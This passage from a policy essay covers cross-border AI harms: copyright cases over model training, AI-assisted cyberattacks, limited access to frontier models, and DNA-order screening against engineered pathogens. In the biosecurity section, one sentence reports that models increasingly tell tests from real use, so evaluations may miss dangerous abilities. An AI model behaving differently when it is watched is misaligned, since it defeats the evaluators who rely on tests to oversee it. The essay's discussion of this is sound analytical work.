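According to Shultz and colleagues, the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. A removal rule can help the woman in Jakarta even though the picture's maker is in Melbourne, as long as the picture is on a platform that must obey the rule. But platforms remove the picture after people have seen it, and often only if the victim finds and reports it herself.

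The British MP Jess Asato has asked a court for an order. A victim who sues doesn't have to wait for a regulator to finish its investigation, and a court can require a defendant to remove an image or stop producing more. But the victim has to pay for the case and identify someone to sue, which is difficult if an anonymous user made the image on an offshore site.

Closing one site may also send its users to others. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which created the American removal rule, on 28 April 2025. MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three forums after these events. They used posts about other kinds of pornography on the same forums to estimate how much deepfake activity would have occurred without the events. Actual activity did not fall below that estimate on any forum, and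 posts and requests increased.

On one forum the increase began before the House vote, so the law and the closure may not explain all of it. The data end in September 2025, before platforms had to meet the 48-hour deadline. They therefore show how users reacted to a new law and the loss of one site, but not what would happen if regulators enforced removal on every large platform.

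## Getty Images v Stability AI and training done abroad

Companies train image generators on copies of other people's pictures, often in one country, and then sell the generators in many. A photographer in Leeds may learn that a company copied her work onto servers in the United States, and that anyone in Britain can download the finished model. Britain could refuse the model, but her work would already have been copied, as were the faces that Clearview scraped.

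Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and others. It sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London for copying millions of pictures from Getty's websites without permission. On 4 November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, ruled mostly for Stability.

### Why Getty dropped its claim about training

Copyright is territorial, so British law governs only copying done in Britain. The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) describes how Stability downloaded the training images to Amazon's cloud servers, and how the processors that trained the model then held temporary copies of them. Getty had to show that some of this copying happened in Britain. After hearing the witnesses in June 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped the claim shortly before closing arguments.

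Getty also dropped its claim that Stable Diffusion's output copied its photographs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. The High Court judge dismissed the abandoned claims in a second ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She required the order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. The case therefore leaves open whether a company may train a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed pictures.

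Getty did win a narrow claim about the model's output. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a garbled watermark from iStock, one of Getty's brands, and the judge found that some of these infringed Getty's trade marks. This claim could succeed even though the model was trained abroad, because it concerned pictures that people generated in Britain. The win changed little in practice, since Stability had already retired those versions.

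### Importing an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright argument was about imports. British law forbids importing an "article", except for private and domestic use, if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops a trader from making pirated CDs in a country with weak copyright law and selling them in London. Getty argued that it applied to Stable Diffusion too, because training the model in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. If the argument had succeeded, an old copyright rule would have restricted imports of AI models based on how their developers trained them.

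Stability replied that only a physical object can be an article, so a downloadable model is not one. The judge disagreed. The 1988 copyright act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". When Parliament passed the act, that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, and today it includes cloud storage. British courts normally interpret old statutes in light of later technology. A narrower reading would also have left authors unprotected whenever someone made and traded copies electronically.

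Stability won on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argued only that Stability had copied its pictures while making the model, not that the model contained any of them. The judge held that this was not enough, because an infringing copy must itself contain a copy at some point. She relied on a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy only during that time. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy.

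This finding depends on how such a model learns. The developer converts each training picture into a compressed form, adds random noise to it, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the noise. A single picture changes the weights only slightly, and other pictures may change them in a different direction. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text.

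An expert witness compared the size of one image collection used in the training, about 220 terabytes, with that of the model's early versions, 3.44 gigabytes. The collection was about 64,000 times as large, so the model could not contain all the pictures, but it could contain a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of some training images. This is known as memorisation, and the most likely cause is that the same image appears many times in the training data. Getty offered no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's pictures.

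Getty's barrister warned that developers could get around copyright by doing the copying abroad and importing the result. The judge answered that Parliament cannot have meant the 1988 act's import rule to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. That answer interprets the act but does not address the barrister's practical concern. According to New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash*, developers may avoid liability by training abroad if the model stores no copies.

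### What an appeal could change

The judge let Getty appeal on the import argument because no court had considered it and reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal does not cover Getty's abandoned claim about training in Britain.

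Even a complete victory for Getty would leave a large gap. In case a higher court disagreed with her, the judge also decided what counts as importing a model. Downloading Stable Diffusion to a computer in Britain counts, and she accepted that people there may have done so millions of times. Using it through Stability's website DreamStudio does not count, because the model runs on servers outside Britain and only the picture reaches the user. Getty conceded this. A developer could avoid the import rule by keeping its weights on foreign servers and selling access online. The rule would affect open-weight models most, although training a closed model may have involved just as much copying.

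Getty is also suing in the United States, where it says the training took place. Getty dropped a case in Delaware and filed a new one in California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. It plans to use facts established in London, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. An American court can award damages for the copying itself, but it will apply American law, including fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

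### Memorised lyrics in Munich

A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists. GEMA had complained that ChatGPT gave users long passages of lyrics by nine well-known authors. The passages were largely word for word and came in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judges concluded that two OpenAI models contained the lyrics in a form users could retrieve, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* notes that the order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI has appealed.

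If a model contains a song, anyone who stores the model in Germany makes a copy there, wherever the training took place. GEMA therefore did not need an import rule.

The two courts disagree less than it may seem. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article from a British journalists' union, argues that the Munich court's view of memorisation contradicts the Getty ruling. But Getty had not claimed that the model memorised its pictures, while GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced its members' lyrics. Lyrics of famous songs are especially easy to memorise because they are short and appear on many websites. Under the London judge's test, a model that contained a photograph could be an infringing copy, so a British claimant with evidence like GEMA's might do better than Getty.

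The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download protection to copy songs, and had trained its models in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the German judges applied American law to the American copying. They decided that the copying was not fair use, because simple prompts produced music very similar to the originals and Suno's service could replace them. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the song.

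The court told Suno to stop copying six works for training in the United States and to stop offering the model in Germany. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* puts the penalty at €250,000 for each breach. The court can enforce the order about Germany more easily, because Suno would have to deal with German customers to break it. If Suno ignored the training order and left the German market, GEMA would face much the same difficulty as the regulators that tried to fine Clearview.

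Few artists could copy GEMA's approach to foreign training. The court heard the case under a German statute that gives collecting societies a special right to sue in Germany, which Bristows notes publishers and record labels do not have. The judgment is not final, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that Suno is considering an appeal.

In a related case before the EU's highest court, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini models. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A ruling along those lines would help publishers whose articles a model reproduces more than photographers whose pictures were only used to train one.

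### A condition for selling in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty that does not depend on memorisation. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. EU law lets developers copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out, for example through a website instruction that crawlers can read. The company's policy must include a way to find and respect these opt-outs. Under one of the act's introductory clauses, the duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by following lower standards.

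Suppose a company in Nevada is collecting pictures for a model it hopes to sell in France, and a French photographer has opted out. American law may allow the company to copy her pictures anyway. But if it wants French customers, it has to leave her pictures out of the dataset, even though it builds the dataset in Nevada. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model.

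Critics can object that the EU is applying its law in Nevada. American legislators and judges have to weigh the interests of artists and developers for themselves, and the European condition may override their decision. Training a separate model for each market would be very expensive, so a developer may follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, which would affect people in countries that had no say in those rules. The text of the act also gives the objection some support. The clause about foreign training is not binding by itself, and the binding article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not normally govern copying in Nevada. A provider could argue that it complies if it does its copying there.

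The defence is that the EU is regulating sales, so the Nevada company may copy what it likes if it sells the model elsewhere. The condition also treats all sellers alike. Without it, a developer in Paris that respected opt-outs would have to compete in France with an American model whose developer ignored them, and would have good reason to move its own training abroad. Countries already require imported cars to meet the same brake standards as domestic ones, though an inspector can test a car's brakes, while a model usually shows no sign of whether its developer respected an opt-out. Rules about how a product is made are also harder to justify under world trade law than rules about the product itself.

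The case for equal treatment is still stronger, at least for European works. If the EU wants its own developers to respect opt-outs, it can hardly exempt their foreign competitors. It has less reason to intervene when an American company copies an American photographer's work in America, although even then a European developer that respected her opt-out would be at a disadvantage.

Bristows reports that the Munich court in the Suno case held that a company may be liable for infringing copyright even if it meets its duties under the AI Act.

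Britain has no such condition. British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial, which gives companies a reason to train commercial models elsewhere. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception similar to the EU's, which would have let copyright owners opt out. Many musicians, writers and publishers opposed it, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. Unless Getty wins its appeal, a company can train a model abroad on works it could not lawfully copy in Britain, then sell the model to British customers. The proposed exception would have narrowed this gap by relaxing the rules for training in Britain, while a condition like the EU's would narrow it by tightening the rules for imported models.

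### What a condition can recover

Suppose the photographer in Leeds earns £40,000 a year from licences, £16,000 from British customers and £24,000 from customers abroad. Generated pictures then take a quarter of her sales in both markets, so she loses £10,000. Even if nobody evaded it, a British ban on the model would restore at most £4,000, and probably less, because British customers could still buy pictures that an agency in New York had generated. The other £6,000 depends on what customers abroad use.

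A market condition acts on different parts of the harm:

| Harm to the photographer | A ban in her country | A condition on training |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that the developer has already made | Remain | Remain, unless it must delete them before selling |
| Copying for future models | Continues abroad | Stops if she opts out and the developer wants the market |
| Competition from pictures generated at home | Falls, apart from leakage | Continues |
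| Competition from pictures generated abroad | Continues | Continues |
| Not knowing whether a developer used her work | Remains | Lessens if the developer must publish details |

The last row matters because Getty dropped its main claim for lack of evidence about where the training took place. After the ruling, Getty called on governments to set stronger transparency rules, Travers Smith reports. The summary the EU requires may help copyright owners find out which collections a developer used, but it need not list every work.

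An opt-out does not protect the photographer from competition. If the Nevada company leaves out her pictures of the Yorkshire moors, it can train on other people's, and its customers may still stop buying hers. A condition can recover some of her lost income only if it makes developers pay. The EU's does so indirectly, because an owner who has opted out can charge for permission to train. GEMA is already trying to do this. According to Bristows, GEMA launched a licensed collection of about 178,000 sound files in July 2026 for companies that build music tools. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it also wants fees for the music these tools generate. Those fees could give composers a share of the income from works that compete with theirs.

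Licensing money may not reach the artists. Suno settled a lawsuit with Warner Music in November 2025 and agreed to a licence. The following June an American musicians' union sued Warner, alleging that it had made AI deals without paying or informing the musicians who had played on the recordings.

Conditions also work better on future models than on existing ones. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* notes that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model. The developer can add filters that block recognisable copies, but may have to retrain the model to exclude a work completely. Neither step changes the copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

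How much a country can demand depends on what its market is worth to the developer. A company that expects to make £50 million a year in Britain will probably comply with a condition that would cost it £20 million, but it will leave if the condition would cost £80 million. Artists would then get no fees, and British users would lose the model, as they would under a ban. A small country could avoid this by adopting the EU's condition as its own, because a developer that already meets it to sell in France would have little more to pay.

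## AI-assisted cyberattacks and access to Claude Mythos

A condition on sales, such as the EU's rule on training data, can influence companies that want customers, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using AI to break into a hospital's computers. Banning AI in the hospital's country doesn't stop the criminal either, because they can run the model in another country.

Such criminals can easily find a model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the spread of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The resellers sell access to commercial models without the developer's permission. A developer can close a reseller's account if it notices the reselling, but it can't cut off access to an open-weight model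 that someone has already downloaded.

### Evidence from the autumn of 2026

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. At that point experts had seen a surge in newly found software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but did not say how large it was.

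The NCSC found that attackers used familiar weaknesses. AI let them search for these faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost, so a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes. For now, the AI programs are easy to detect because they produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has published more detailed preliminary figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). It received 166 reports of such leaks in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The rate rose from about 10 reports a day in September to about 52 a day in October. The number of people affected since April reached 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, but this counts many people more than once, according to Xinhua's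 *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

The number of attacks probably rose by less than the number of reports. A company and its contractor may both report the same leak, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its clients. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, an information service run by Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The statistics also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they miss some leaks. The role of AI is less certain than the increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only a belief that AI tools helped with many of the leaks.

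On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns around the world since at least October against targets that include government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not name victims or culprits or announce any arrests. The country's cybersecurity agency added that it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal, state and local bodies that involved automated AI tools. The United States makes most of the leading models, so building AI at home evidently does not make a country immune either.

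### More recorded flaws and a steady share exploited

Researchers are finding software flaws much faster than before. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 public records of flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. It also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as before.

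A steady share of 1.4% would still give attackers twice as many flaws to use, since 1.4% of 48,150 is about 670 and 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, warns against dividing one count by the other. The organisation behind the records has let more bodies issue them, so the number of records would have grown even if the number of flaws had not.

Google's count of exploited flaws avoids that problem. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds over 2025. Google's totals are far below those implied by VulnCheck's percentage, presumably because the two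 use different definitions, but both suggest that exploitation is rising.

The increase in recorded flaws is partly good news, since a software maker can repair a flaw once someone reports it. In July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was still helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has since warned that attackers will probably gain more than defenders in the short term, because organisations cannot yet rely on AI to defend a network by itself.

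### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

If defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, a country that refuses AI gives up some protection. No large country has refused it, but for a while in 2026 most of the world had no access to one powerful model, Claude Mythos.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. According to *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht's essay on countries that build no frontier AI, the initial list included no firms or governments outside the United States, not even those of American allies. When Anthropic told the US government that it wanted to widen access, the government intervened, citing security and limited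 computing power. By late May a small group of American firms had a head start of about two months.

Access widened on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Claude Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. If those included requests to look for software flaws, security staff abroad still got less help than the members of Glasswing.

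The wider access lasted three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Leicht describes the order as a way to settle a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, and writes that it effectively cut off global access to Fable 5. Italians lost ChatGPT in 2023 because their own regulator objected to it, but in June 2026 a security team in Milan could lose Fable 5 because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

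### What a country loses without such a model

How much defenders lose without access to a model depends on what the model does well. They mainly need help finding flaws, because they cannot repair a flaw they do not know about. A model that is good at exploiting flaws still helps them somewhat, since it can show which flaws are dangerous and need repair first.

Searching for flaws before attackers do can help, as an invented example shows. A hospital's booking system has 100 flaws, and an AI search finds 60% of the flaws present. If the hospital doesn't use AI, foreign attackers who do will find 60. If the hospital searches first and repairs the 60 flaws it finds, 40 remain and the attackers find 24. But if its programmers have time to repair only 30, 70 remain and the attackers find 42. The benefit would be larger if both sides used similar tools that tended to find the same flaws.

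Large software projects can repair flaws quickly. According to Martin, Horne said in November that the programmers who maintain the core of Linux, a free operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. A hospital with two programmers could not work at that pace, and might gain more from hiring a third programmer than from a better AI model.

Countries outside Glasswing had other ways to benefit from AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the flaws recorded by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total, and the rest came from many researchers and companies with their own tools. When an American firm repairs a widely used program, a ministry in Nairobi can install the same update. Those updates don't cover software that only the ministry uses, such as its own tax system, and nobody abroad is likely to search that software for flaws for free.

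Leicht argues that cyber defence may have no fixed level of "good enough", because the protection a country needs depends on how strong its adversary's AI is. On his view, even a short delay matters. The NCSC's findings suggest that a short delay mattered less in the autumn of 2026, because many attackers were using cheap open models to find old weaknesses. A defender with the previous year's model could have found many of the same weaknesses, so a two-month wait for Mythos probably did much less damage than refusing all AI would have. Leicht's argument is stronger when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service with a frontier model. He cites early media reports that the US National Security Agency may already have used Mythos in offensive operations.

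No one has compared break-ins in countries with and without access to models like Claude Mythos, so the harm from being excluded can only be inferred. Lacking these models may also leave a country poorer through the effects on trade, which is a separate harm.

### Patching, backups and reporting

Governments can still prevent many attacks by getting domestic organisations to install updates. Google's researchers found that attackers were increasingly using flaws that software makers had already fixed and announced, against victims who had not yet installed the fix.

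AI makes it more dangerous to install security updates slowly. Suppose a hospital installs each update 30 days after its release, and attackers need 25 days from the release to build an attack on the flaw it fixes. The hospital is exposed for 5 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the exposure grows to 25 days, although the hospital has changed nothing. To get back to 5 days of exposure, it would have to install updates within 10 days.

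Faster updating also has drawbacks. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on the computers that run its scanners, and it may need to switch those computers off for a time. According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years. A government could pay for technicians at small hospitals that have none, which would help whichever AI models the country allows.

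Backups limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A hospital with a recent copy of its records, kept where intruders can't reach it, can start working again without paying a ransom. The copy does not help patients whose records the intruders have stolen and threaten to publish.

Prompt reporting of a breach helps the companies that are attacked next. Japan requires companies to report a personal data breach within three to five days of discovering it, and the government saw from those reports how sharply leaks had increased by October. It promised a package of emergency measures at the end of that month. Without the duty to report, each company might have treated its own breach as an isolated case.

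### The weakened encryption

Some of the harm from AI research abroad reaches a country even if no one attacks it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

Cryptography protects a bank transfer or a medical file by turning it into text that only someone with the right key can read. Its security depends on mathematical problems that would take anyone without the key far too long to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so they affect a country that has banned AI as much as one that uses it everywhere. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

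Organisations can respond by switching to newer methods. The US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems moving earlier.

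Any government can order its own departments to do the same, and it doesn't need a licence or an AI model. But the new method only works if both sides of a connection support it. If a Kenyan bank offers it on its website, a customer whose phone is too old to support it will still connect with the old method, or not at all. The bank also depends on its foreign partners to secure the messages they exchange. Switching doesn't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied. If the old method is later broken, whoever has the copies can read them.

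The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, which makes it harder for criminals to repeat the discovery but also means that most governments have to plan an expensive change without knowing exactly what is wrong. Britain was better placed because the US had briefed the British cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). A country without such a relationship with the US can follow the public advice but can't check how urgent it is.

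### Fraud and political persuasion from abroad

Fraudsters abroad can use AI to write a convincing message in the victim's language or to imitate a relative's voice on the phone. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted scams are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Banning AI in the victim's country doesn't stop fraudsters abroad from using it. Her government can require her bank to delay unusual transfers, and she can hang up and call her relative on a number she already has. These measures work because the fraudster has to get the money out of an account in her country.

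Political persuasion has no step at which a bank could intervene. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. A foreign government could therefore use AI in place of some writers it would otherwise pay.

If a country suspected a foreign government of slanting a popular chatbot, it could block the chatbot. It would be harder to stop foreign accounts from posting AI-written arguments on social networks, which a democracy will not want to close. These posts may have a smaller effect in an election than in an experiment, because voters can scroll past posts that participants would be asked to read.

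### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

Many security specialists would say that none of this calls for new policy. The NCSC concluded in November that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it also expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing what they want. If this is right, a government should fund updates and backups before diplomacy.

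A careful company can still lose its data through a careless supplier. The 2,200 companies affected through KARTE could all have had good security of their own. In November Japan had 52 breaches at providers of cloud services for businesses, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer, according to the survey reported in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*. Such providers often serve clients in several countries, so a client's government may have no power to inspect the provider.

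Best practice may also have to become much more demanding. A week after its reassuring conclusion, the NCSC published the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours. Success in a test network does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company, but few hospitals can install every update within hours.

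### Where governments need each other

Fixing software flaws already depends on people abroad. An organisation can install a security update only after someone has found the flaw, told the software's maker and given it time to write a repair. The finder may be in Germany, the maker in California and the users all over the world. Governments can help by agreeing that finders should report flaws to the software's maker promptly and not publish the details before a repair is ready. A state that keeps a flaw secret so that its spies can use it leaves users of the software exposed both abroad and at home.

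Policing needs international cooperation because a Portuguese detective cannot arrest someone in Kazakhstan. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention commits its members to help one another collect electronic evidence. Russia and China have not joined, and a suspect who stays in a country that refuses to help is fairly safe from arrest. But some suspects travel, and in November 2026 The Record reported that Italy had extradited a Kazakh suspected of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

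Shared access to defensive tools is the hardest of these to arrange. Each additional organisation that can use a model like Mythos adds a risk that criminals will steal access or an insider will misuse it. Leicht expects developers and the US government to favour trusted and American buyers, partly because of this risk and partly because computing power is scarce. But a flaw in a program used worldwide endangers American users too, so the United States gains when foreigners find and report it.

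Governments could share the results of a search for software flaws without sharing the model. An American organisation with access could examine a foreign ministry's tax software and send back a list of flaws. The ministry would have to trust the organisation with the code and with a list of ways to break in.

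## Engineered pathogens and the screening of DNA orders

An outbreak that someone started with AI's help is the clearest example of a harm that a country cannot keep out by refusing AI, because an infectious disease passes from person to person and enters a country with ordinary travellers. A cyberattack has to reach each victim's computer, which the victim can do something to secure.

Suppose someone in one country uses advice generated by an AI model running in a second, orders biological material from a company in a third and causes an outbreak that spreads to a fourth. The fourth country's rules on AI, laboratories and sales of biological material would not have applied to any of the earlier steps. A resident who never uses AI is no safer from the outbreak than a neighbour who does, though both can accept a vaccine if there is one.

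Governments have looked for a step they can control. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) identifies it as the making of DNA, when a sequence on a computer becomes physical material. Laboratories that develop medicines or crops routinely order DNA from specialised companies. Before shipping an order, a company can screen it by checking whether it resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

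### How much AI adds to the risk

The best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. A random 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

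Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

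Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, a gap that chance alone could plausibly produce. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could thus have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but it probably did not increase it tenfold.

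That estimate covers beginners using mid-2025 models. It does not show how much AI helps a trained biologist, and the models have improved since. Developers report their own tests in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Neither judgment measures how many more people could succeed in a laboratory, so the size of AI's contribution in late 2026 is unknown.

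Experts also disagree about how much warning such tests would give. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Such a jump could occur because steady progress on each step of a project can rapidly raise the chance of completing all of them. If a person has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%.

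The same arithmetic is some reason to trust testing, because evaluators who measure each step would see the improvement before many people could finish the project. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Laboratory trials with human participants are less vulnerable to this problem, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues began one in June 2025 and published the results the following February, after developers had released newer models.

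Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. These safeguards protect people in every country, including those that banned the models. But other models may be released without them, which is one reason to screen DNA orders as well.

### Nineteen careful suppliers and one careless one

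Screening is a weakest-link problem when buyers can choose their supplier. Suppose twenty companies sell DNA, and nineteen check both the order and the customer. A malicious buyer who knows which company does not check will order from it, so only screening by that company would stop the sale.

If one of 20 companies is careless, a buyer who does not know which one has a 5% chance of choosing it first. If the careful companies only refuse suspicious orders, the buyer can keep trying until a company accepts. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* pointed out this danger in 2024. If the careful companies also report the buyer, and the police act before the next attempt, the chance of success stays at 5%. With only ten careful companies, it would be 50%. So when buyers are uncertain and suppliers report them, each additional careful company reduces the danger,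 even if some companies remain careless.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) includes two goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, and public information should leave a malicious buyer unsure which companies might let an order through. The second goal is awkward for regulators, because honest laboratories need to know which suppliers a government has approved, and a public list would give everyone else the same information.

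Screening worldwide is far short of nineteen in twenty. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map of more than 700 suppliers, only 69 of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without publicising it, and the map counts companies rather than orders. Mehta and Hopkins found that major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. The share of orders screened is therefore probably much higher than one in ten, but a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

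Companies that do not screen DNA orders free-ride on those that do, and may take customers from them because they can offer lower prices and faster delivery. Yet Zakaria and colleagues attribute much of the screening gap in poorer countries to missing rules and high costs rather than opposition. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. A rich country might therefore reduce its own risk more by paying for a foreign supplier's screening software than by tightening checks at home. The Common Mechanism, a screening tool developed by specialists from four continents, already aims to help such suppliers. Its host organization is Swiss, which avoids the appearance that one government controls the tool.

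Zakaria and colleagues also caution against demanding the most advanced checks from every supplier at once. A small supplier that cannot meet the standard may give up on screening, but even a basic check of orders and customers would stop some misuse. Laboratory oversight, export controls and disease surveillance can catch some of what a basic check misses.

### Binding and voluntary rules in late 2026

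RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for a government to expand screening: voluntary guidance, which Britain uses; conditions on public funding and purchasing, which the United States uses; and a law covering the whole market, which the EU has proposed.

| Place | Measure | Whom it binds in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, as the policy takes effect |
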